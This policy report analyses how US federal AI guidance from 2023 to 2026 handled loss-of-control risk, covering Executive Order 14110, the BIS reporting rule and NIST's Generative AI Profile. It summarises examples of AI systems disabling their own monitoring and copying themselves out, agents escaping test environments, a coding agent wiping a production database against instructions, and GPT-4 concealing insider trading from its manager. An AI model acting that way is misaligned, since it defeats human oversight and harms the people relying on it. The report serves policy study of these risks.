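# How US federal AI guidance has treated loss of control since 2023

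## What loss of control means and how federal AI guidance works

In AI policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 listed evasion of human control as one of three example dangers that could make a large AI model a national concern. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency left speculative risks of future systems out of its guidance on generative AI, but the reporting rule the department proposed that September kept the order's definition, including evasion of human control. Federal documents of 2025 put cyber, biological and chemical risks first. In summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke out of test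 environments. By October, three agencies had issued guidance on what a company should do when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take.

The documents differ in legal force and seldom use the same words, so their sequence doesn't reliably show how much official concern rose and fell over those three years.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Loss of control differs from misuse and malfunction. A person who gets a chatbot's help in making a nerve agent has misused it, because the person intends the harm. A chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer's brief has malfunctioned. Nobody wanted the error, but anyone who notices it can delete it and carry on. An example of loss of control would be an AI agent that is told to tidy up a company's servers, then switches off its own monitoring and copies itself to an outside machine that the staff cannot reach.

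NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar division, listing misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as separate sources of harm. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump, on 29 September 2026, ordered federal agencies to use for AI. It does not mean AI that exceeds human ability.

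Misuse and loss of control are harder to distinguish when someone wants an AI system to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, notes that people could direct a system to undermine human control out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control, or attachment to the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the deliberate release of a highly autonomous system as one route to loss of control.

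NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described loss of control more narrowly in their October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Under that guidance, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or file that the agent reads, therefore counts as instruction, as does a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in a model. An agent that a saboteur released with orders to spread would fit the Singapore description but not the federal one, unless it did something the saboteur had not ordered.

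Loss of control and criminal misuse can involve the same abilities, even where the categories do not overlap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that persuasion and autonomous replication matter to both. Federal officials may therefore learn something about loss of control from testing whether a model can copy itself, even if they ordered the test because they were worried about criminals. The test will not show whether the model would copy itself unprompted.

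### Degrees, and where definitions disagree

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the standard example.

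The scheme has two scales: severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). To find cases, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both scales and converted it to points:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

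A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, the top of the range, scores 100. The border between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 risk assessment led by the Department of Homeland Security, in which a cyberattack on data qualified as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. They adjusted that figure for inflation.

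This framework works better as a vocabulary than as a measurement. It proved too hard to put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so each scenario has the same figure on both axes and the graph effectively has one dimension. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, which leaves the Deviation band empty. Yet Stix and colleagues discuss a real incident that seems to belong in that band, in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

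Whether the wiped database was a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the fuller text, which adds possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. The wiped database fits the EU definition because the user could not reliably direct the system. It does not fit the definition in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues noticed that the 2025 wording did not address cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 edition includes these by covering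 cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition than either, including any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers many everyday cases of software not following its rules.

Writers also disagree about how intelligent a system must be to cause loss of control. Some reserve the term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the broadest view, arguing that if control means setting goals and reaching them, people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time.

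*Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older picture of loss of control as a single threshold with a gradual build-up through drift and dependency. Researchers often call the gradual kind "passive" and use "active" for systems that work against oversight. The two kinds call for different remedies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches accidental cases, including overdependence, with measures like circuit breakers, and adversarial cases with an escalating response. The federal wording of 2023 and 2026 concerns the active kind. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

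### The documents and their force

Federal statements about AI come in six main forms, and they differ a great deal in what they can make anyone do.

| Document | Who issues it | Who can withdraw it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | The same or a later President; Congress, where it supplied the power | Federal agencies; others only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President power over them |
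| National security memorandum | The President | As for an executive order | Chiefly agencies with national security work |
| Agency rule | An agency acting under a statute | The agency, through a new rule; Congress; a court | The companies and people it covers |
| NIST guidance | NIST | NIST, sometimes on White House instructions | Nobody by itself |
| Policy plan | The White House | The White House | No company; agencies treat it as direction from above |
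| Voluntary accord | Government and companies together | Any signatory can walk away | Nobody in law |

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that an executive order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the President. Such orders can be issued quickly, but they can also be undone quickly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, courts review what agencies do to carry out an order but not the President's own acts.

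The September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" shows the limits of such orders. Agencies had to change their vocabulary immediately, but Dickey observes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stayed the same. President Trump had to ask Congress to write the new term into law.

A national security memorandum is a type of presidential directive. The Congressional Research Service (2001) described the difference between memoranda and executive orders as more one of form than of substance. However, a statute requires the government to publish most executive orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, and Richards cites a scholar's argument that a President can avoid this by calling the directive something else.

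Agency rules bind private companies more directly than the other forms of guidance, but they take the longest to make. An agency needs authority from a statute, and it normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. Repeal usually requires the same steps, so a new administration cannot drop a finished rule as easily as it can an executive order.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance to help organisations manage the risks of AI systems that they design, build or use. NIST wrote it at the direction of Congress, with more than 240 contributing organisations, and divided the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Voluntary guidance like this can become binding if an order, contract or statute requires somebody to follow it.

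A policy plan lists what an administration wants done, and agencies carry it out with powers they already have. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put no duty on companies. Such a plan can still change the text of technical guidance. This one directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its 2023 framework.

Voluntary accords depend on the signatories' good faith. When seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which has six corporate signatories, calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called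 it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

### Four questions for each document

A reader who wants to know what the government took seriously, and when, can put the same four questions to every one of these texts:

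1. Does it name the risk?
2. In what words?
3. Does any duty or test attach to those words?
4. What reason do the drafters give for including the risk or leaving it out?

The second question guards against both false matches and missed ones. Stix and colleagues found federal cybersecurity documents that use "loss of control" for unauthorised access to personal data, and road-safety documents that use it for a car that skids off its driver's intended path. A search for the phrase can therefore return documents about privacy breaches, and it can miss a passage about AI systems that deceive their overseers if the passage doesn't use those words.

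The third question is usually the most informative. A single clause in a definition can matter a great deal if a reporting duty depends on that definition, while a page of concern in a foreword may not require anyone to do anything.

It is much harder to interpret a document that doesn't mention loss of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works chosen for their bearing on AI's future dangers, and most never used the words "loss of control". Stix and colleagues suspect that the term is too new. A document's scope can also explain the omission. Guidance on misuse doesn't cover actions that an AI takes without being instructed to, and a general list, such as the twelve risks in NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, can't include every risk.

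The wording of a federal document also does not necessarily reflect one agency's view. Richards writes that an official usually drafts an executive order, the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other agencies, and the agencies argue over the precise wording, commonly through at least three drafts. The President seldom takes part at that stage. A phrase may disappear because one department objected to it, or because two departments could not agree on a definition. When the White House tells NIST to delete a word, the deletion is evidence of what the White House wanted, but very little evidence of what NIST's scientists think.

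An agency that lists only well-documented harms might also leave out loss of control because the evidence for it looks thin, even if the agency doesn't consider the danger unlikely. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the risk. They warn that loss of control may look less well supported than comparably dangerous risks with simpler causes. One reason is that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous behaviours under realistic conditions.

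An omission can be meaningful when a new text replaces an old one and drops a phrase, because somebody probably chose to drop it. If the drafters explain the choice, readers have much less to guess at. Even then, the reason may be the agency's remit or the state of the evidence, rather than a belief that the danger is small.

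## Executive Order 14110 and the evasion of human control

On 21 July 2023, three months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including a promise to test for one ability that bears on loss of control. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

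The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. The companies agreed to red-team their models (have testers attack them to find weaknesses) and to give "significant attention" to five areas. These were biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; tool use, including the ability to control physical systems; societal risks such as bias; and the ability of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate".

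Self-replication matters for loss of control because an operator who shuts down one copy of a system has not stopped the others. The commitments list self-replication without explaining why, and they never mention deception or human oversight. A red team could have covered the item by checking whether a model would copy itself on a criminal's orders.

The promise was also weak. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the companies did not have to test existing systems. A later version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*, kept self-replication but limited the whole list to what was "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company that thought its model could not copy itself could therefore skip the test. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the Centre for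 the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, pointed out that the commitments also did not say how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model.

### How the order defined a dangerous model

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated 30 October 2023, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Under section 3(k), an AI model falls into this category if it meets all of these conditions:

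- It learns from broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, without labels from people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

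The words "such as by" then lead into three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

1. making it much easier for people without expertise to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
2. helping attackers to mount powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

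The last of these, the third criterion, is the order's most direct statement about loss of control.

The conditions on data, training method, size and breadth fit almost any large language model, so only the condition on dangerous tasks distinguishes dangerous models from other large ones. The three dangers follow the words "such as by", which makes them examples rather than a complete list. Evasion of human control was therefore one way to meet the condition, but not a requirement. A model with no ability to deceive could still qualify because of the information it could provide about pathogens, or because of a danger that the order did not list.

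Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the phrase "easily modified" in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a set of expert notes on the order. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards may cost only a few hundred. Companies often train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, and other people can easily train those refusals away. The definition's closing sentence addresses the same problem. It covers a model even if its developer supplies safeguards meant to keep users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities, so officials had to judge the model by what it could do without them.

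The order's definition refers to "high levels of performance at tasks," which describes a model's abilities. That suits weapons and cyberattacks, where the user supplies the intent and the model supplies the skill. It suits loss of control less well, because that danger also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked. A model that could deceive its overseers but never did would still meet the definition.

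The third criterion is also unclear about who does the evading. It could mean that a model hides its actions from the people running it, or that a person uses the model to get around somebody else's oversight, as when a trader has it disguise transactions from a compliance department. The sentence about safeguards favours the second reading, because it refers to "users" who take advantage of unsafe capabilities. The phrase "human control" favours the first, since there would be little reason to specify "human" if the evader were human too. The first reading seems more natural, but the text does not settle the matter, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had to offer its own interpretation in 2024.

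On either reading, the evasion has to work through "deception or obfuscation". That wording does not obviously cover an agent that openly ignores a command to stop, an agent that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or the gradual, "passive" kind of loss of control.

### What companies had to report

To put duties on private companies, the order drew on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War that lets the President demand information from industry for the national defence. Section 4.2 of the White House order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or that had shown an intent to do so. The companies had to report on three subjects:

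- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers, which are all a thief needs to run the model), and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Companies were to report the results of red-teaming based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of subjects. The table compares that interim list with the July commitments and the definition.

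| Danger | July 2023 commitments | Order's definition | Order's interim red-team list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological |
| Cyber operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting through software or tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes, with "propagation" |
| Evading human control by deception | No | Yes | No |
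| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No |

The interim list follows the July commitments more closely than it follows the definition. Weapons and cyber operations appear in all three columns, so a company that tested for them covered part of the definition. Deception of overseers appears only in the definition. Self-replication is the closest item on the interim list to a test of control, but it is a different ability from deception, since a model could copy itself openly or lie to its operators without ever leaving its server.

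The duty also covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a company with no self-replication tests had no self-replication results to send. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that this mattered less than it might seem. The order didn't oblige companies to red-team, they wrote, but a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That pressure would have been strongest for the subjects on the list, and it gave companies little reason to invent a test for deception.

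In his notes for CNAS, Scharre also pointed out that the order did not say what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate, and that companies did not need approval to release a model. If a company had reported that its model could deceive its overseers, officials would have learned of the problem without gaining any new power to stop the release.

Elsewhere, the order gave agencies substantial work on weapons and cyber operations, but no comparable assignment on the evasion of human control. The Department of Energy had to build tools to evaluate whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the President on AI and CBRN weapons, and the Department of Defense had to commission a study of biosecurity from the National Academies. The order's instruction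 to NIST on evaluating harmful capabilities gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

### A threshold that measured size

Companies had to report their training plans in advance, before anyone could test the model for dangerous abilities. The order therefore based its threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company can estimate beforehand. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. A separate threshold covered large computing clusters, whose owners had to report their location and total computing power.

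Based on Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, roughly 10,000 chips would take a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A simple rule of thumb connects the threshold to the size of a model and its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains the calculation. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four, for a total of six.

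Take a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10¹³):

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶

This model would just cross the general threshold. The rule also agrees with published estimates. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which calculated how much data suits a model of a given size, lists 1.59 × 10²⁶ operations for training a trillion-parameter model on 26.5 trillion tokens.

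The same table shows that a model could meet the definition and still fall far below the reporting threshold. Training a model with 67 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 6.9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 per cent of the number that triggered a report. Such a model has enough parameters for the definition, and it might have any of the three dangerous abilities.

The biological threshold departed from the definition in the other direction, by covering models that didn't seem to fit it. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of biological data would cross the threshold, although 10 billion is hardly "tens of billions" and a model that handles only biological sequences is not applicable across a wide range of contexts. Tim Fist of CNAS thought it made sense to include such narrow models because they offered a fairly clear way for someone to do great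 harm in the near term.

Officials set the general threshold to cover future models but not existing ones. Scharre cited leaked information that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. He estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every ten months, which would take developers from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about two years. Heim and Koessler used a doubling time of about six months, which would shorten that to 14 months. They found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, though one model was estimated to exceed the biological threshold.

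Training operations are easy to count but only indirectly related to danger. According to Heim and Koessler, more operations tend to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to increase its abilities, which in turn tends to increase risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in operations would. Such techniques could make a model at GPT-4's level as capable as one trained above the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk.

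Heim and Koessler nevertheless defended the threshold as a first filter. A regulator can use it to pick out the few models that deserve attention, then test them for particular abilities and decide what precautions they need. Heim and Koessler thought the order largely followed this plan. That seems right for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because companies above the threshold had to report red-team results on those dangers. For evasion of human control, they had to report only the results of any self-replication tests. A company could report everything the order required without examining whether its model would deceive the people overseeing it.

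A different filter might have suited the third criterion better. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how independently they work. Independence is more closely related to loss of control than training size is, because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that acts for days without supervision. But a developer cannot measure it before training, and the same model may work under close supervision for one customer and almost none for another.

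### The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed

The Commerce Department began collecting information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and defence-industry surveys, sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, the Federal Register (2024) published BIS's proposal for a permanent rule.

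The proposed rule copied the order's definition almost word for word, including the third criterion, but based its reporting requirement on computing power. A company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within the next six months, to acquire a large enough computing cluster or to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the model could deceive anyone. Training a smaller model would not have triggered a report, even if the model regularly hid its actions. BIS intended to handle biological models in a separate survey.

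Notifications were due every quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. The questions had to cover training work, the security of the weights, red-team results, and other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. Under the rule, the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so BIS could have asked companies directly about deception but was not required to. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

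The bureau gave the third criterion even less attention when it explained the rule. The Federal Register notice quotes the definition in its opening pages but stops just before the three examples. The bureau then argues that the government needs to know whether defence manufacturers can obtain these models, whether the models are reliable enough to prevent dangerous accidents and can withstand cyberattacks, and whether adversaries could use them to develop weapons. It does mention self-replication tests, but in the passage about foreign adversaries and non-state actors. In its announcement, BIS likewise emphasised reliability, resistance to cyberattack and a low risk of misuse by adversaries.

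The rule's legal basis may partly explain this. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which covers information needed to carry out the act, and the act is meant to ensure that industry can supply the national defence. An argument about AI systems that deceive their developers would have needed more explanation to fit that purpose than arguments about military equipment and hostile states.

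Critics still thought BIS was stretching the act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the act was an emergency statute, which the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), he acknowledged that continuous reporting was new, since agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry. But he noted that the section's wording is broad, that the act defines "national defense" to include such things as critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties had used the act for other civilian purposes.

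The companies themselves did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time to answer questions and handle the information securely. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely and that BIS would probably put some version of the rule into effect soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

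AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which uses a copy of the text from 15 November 2024. The instruction to write the rule lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records. Any administration could still use the Defense Production Act to seek the same information.

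### Whether it was too early to name the danger

Scharre thought that all three dangers in the definition were "somewhat speculative" when the order came out. He added that the most advanced models had shown early signs of the relevant abilities, which suggested that later systems could have them. His colleague Bill Drexel noted a forecast about biological weapons from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had told a Senate committee in July 2023 that a straightforward extrapolation of existing systems suggested AI would provide serious help with such weapons within two to three years. Drexel said it remained to be seen whether Amodei was right.

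The argument for naming uncertain dangers early is that governments need time to prepare. Caleb Withers, also writing for CNAS, observed that foundation models had been improving steadily but nobody could predict exactly when a new kind of ability would appear. He thought many disputes over how strongly to regulate AI stemmed from different guesses about when models would become an acute threat to national security. If the government built up its testing skills early, it could respond to evidence as it arrived, and in proportion, without first settling who had guessed correctly.

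Bullock made a related argument about the reporting rule. Officials must collect some information to learn which information they need and what it means. An agency that waits until a model is plainly dangerous will be reading its first safety reports during an emergency. The burden of starting early was also modest, if BIS was right that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned that rules with specific technical thresholds may go out of date as AI changes, while broader principles are ambiguous. The third criterion was ambiguous, since it was never clear what a model would have to do to meet it. Naming the danger in the order could also give the impression that someone was dealing with it.

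Withers's argument is persuasive in hindsight, given that AI agents broke out of test environments less than three years after the order. But it supports preparing for AI that evades human control, and the order required very little such preparation. If Scharre was right, biological weapons and cyberattacks were speculative dangers too, yet the White House assigned agencies to work on them, so uncertainty does not explain the difference. The officials who drafted the order may have thought the evidence was stronger for those two dangers, or they may simply have known which departments to ask. The government already had experts on pathogens and software vulnerabilities, but no department had long experience with machines that mislead their operators.

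## The NIST Generative AI Profile and its twelve risks

Executive Order 14110 also directed the Commerce Department to have NIST write guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, as a companion to NIST's voluntary 2023 risk framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the same main title as the 2023 document, so it is easier to identify by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. The twelve risks it lists do not include loss of control.

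NIST posted a draft on 29 April 2024. In a Federal Register (2024) notice, it requested comments on that draft and three others it had written under the order. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that a public working group of 2,500 members had contributed and that the draft offered developers 400 ways to manage particular threats. Comments closed at the start of June. NIST approved the final text, which has 212 suggested actions, on 25 July.

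### How the Profile works

The Profile describes the risks in its second section and lists the actions in its third, in tables that follow the four functions of the 2023 framework: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST gives each action a code and tags it with the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.3-007 is the seventh action under GV-1.3, the part of the "govern" function about how much risk management an organisation needs. The action is to devise a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST tags it with CBRN, information security and information integrity.

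The NIST Generative AI Profile tags its suggested actions by risk, so a company worried about CBRN weapons can search for that tag and collect a list of tasks. Loss of control has no tag, even though a plan to halt a dangerous system would help address it.

The working group's remit also narrowed the Profile. The group dealt with only four topics: governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from and who has altered it). NIST wrote most of the actions around those topics and covered only some parts of the 2023 framework.

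The twelve risks appear in alphabetical order, so their positions don't indicate priority:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons and other dangerous materials.
2. **Confabulation:** false content that a system presents with confidence.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime.
4. **Data privacy:** leaks and unauthorised use of personal information.
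5. **Environmental impacts:** the energy and other resources that AI consumes.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenisation:** discrimination, or outputs that are too much alike.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people misjudging AI systems, relying on them too heavily or becoming attached to them.
8. **Information integrity:** misinformation and disinformation.
9. **Information security:** easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
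10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including synthetic images of child sexual abuse.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

The entries on CBRN and information security correspond to two of the three example dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST quotes that definition in a footnote but stops before the clause about serious risks, which contains all three examples. The omission of the third example therefore isn't a sign that NIST objected to it in particular.

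### The rule on evidence

NIST limited the list to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. As an example of what it had left out, it gave "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. (The National Telecommunications and Information Administration reasoned in a similar way that month, in its report on models with downloadable weights.)

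NIST did not name the speculative risks it had in mind. Loss of control is a likely candidate, because at least two sets of reviewers had just asked NIST to cover it. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), all affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an entry on the danger that people might lose meaningful control over increasingly autonomous AI. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, proposed an entry on misalignment, where an AI system's goals or behaviour do not match what people intend. MIRI acknowledged that these risks "may seem speculative" but pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were monitoring them.

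Murray and colleagues had also asked NIST to state the scope of its list, including the time frame. The evidence rule largely does this, so NIST may have followed their advice on scope in a way that kept it from following their advice on loss of control.

The evidence rule does not follow from NIST's own definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Under that definition, an unlikely event can be a large risk. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion. The rule depends instead on how much is known about the event, and leaving a risk off the list was a way of coping with how little that often was. NIST wrote that some risks were unknown, that others were hard to estimate, and that the science of measuring AI and its safety was generally immature.

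### How CBRN weapons and cyberattacks passed

Although the Profile excludes speculative risks of future systems, its discussion of CBRN weapons opens with the words "In the future". NIST reported that, in recent studies of biological attack planning, language models had provided "minimal assistance" beyond that of a search engine. It added that anyone making such a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment, and that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools. NIST was partly concerned about specialised biological design tools, which might one day help someone design new harmful agents.

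CBRN probably passed because NIST took an "evidence base" to mean that researchers had studied the risk, whether or not they had found much danger. The Profile links to studies by OpenAI and RAND that tested whether people with a language model made better plans than people with only the internet. Researchers can repeat such a test on each new model, so it is useful to an organisation even when the result is reassuring.

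On that reading, deception by AI systems arguably belonged on the list too. Murray and colleagues cited several works on the subject from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation, where it traded on inside information and then hid the reason from its manager. The experiment found worrying behaviour in an existing model, which the biological studies mostly did not. It was still far from showing that a model could escape human control in ordinary use, but the biological studies were also far from showing that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

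NIST broadened the CBRN entry between April and July. The draft covered information about weapons and "other dangerous biological materials". The final version added design capabilities and extended the entry to dangerous materials of any kind. Some readers had thought the draft too relaxed about these risks. In *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the RAND result applied only to models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can refuse or filter requests to those models, but not once people can download them.

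The evidence on information security was stronger. NIST cited reports that language models could already find some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The entry also covers attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model's weights, tampering with its training data, and prompt injection. In all of NIST's examples here, the attacker is a human rather than an AI system acting without instructions.

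### What changed in human-AI configuration

In the draft, the entry on human-AI configuration came closest to the third criterion. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024) reproduces the draft's definitions, which makes it possible to compare the two versions item by item. (Holistic AI sells software for AI governance.)

| Item in the definition | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
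|---|---|---|
| Aversion to using AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Automation bias or over-reliance | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned or misspecified goals | Yes | No |
| "Deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | Yes | No |
| Treating AI systems as if they were human | Yes | Yes, if "inappropriately" |
| Emotional entanglement with AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by people | Yes | No |

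The draft named both misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour, but NIST removed them. The remaining definition covers only human reactions and mistakes.

The draft's phrase about deception echoes the order's "deception or obfuscation" but is narrower. It attributes the behaviour to "programming or anticipated human validation", which seems to mean that a system deceives people because someone built it to, or because it expects their approval. The order described deception as a means for a model to evade control. The draft did not mention evading control, so even in April NIST had not listed loss of control as a risk in itself.

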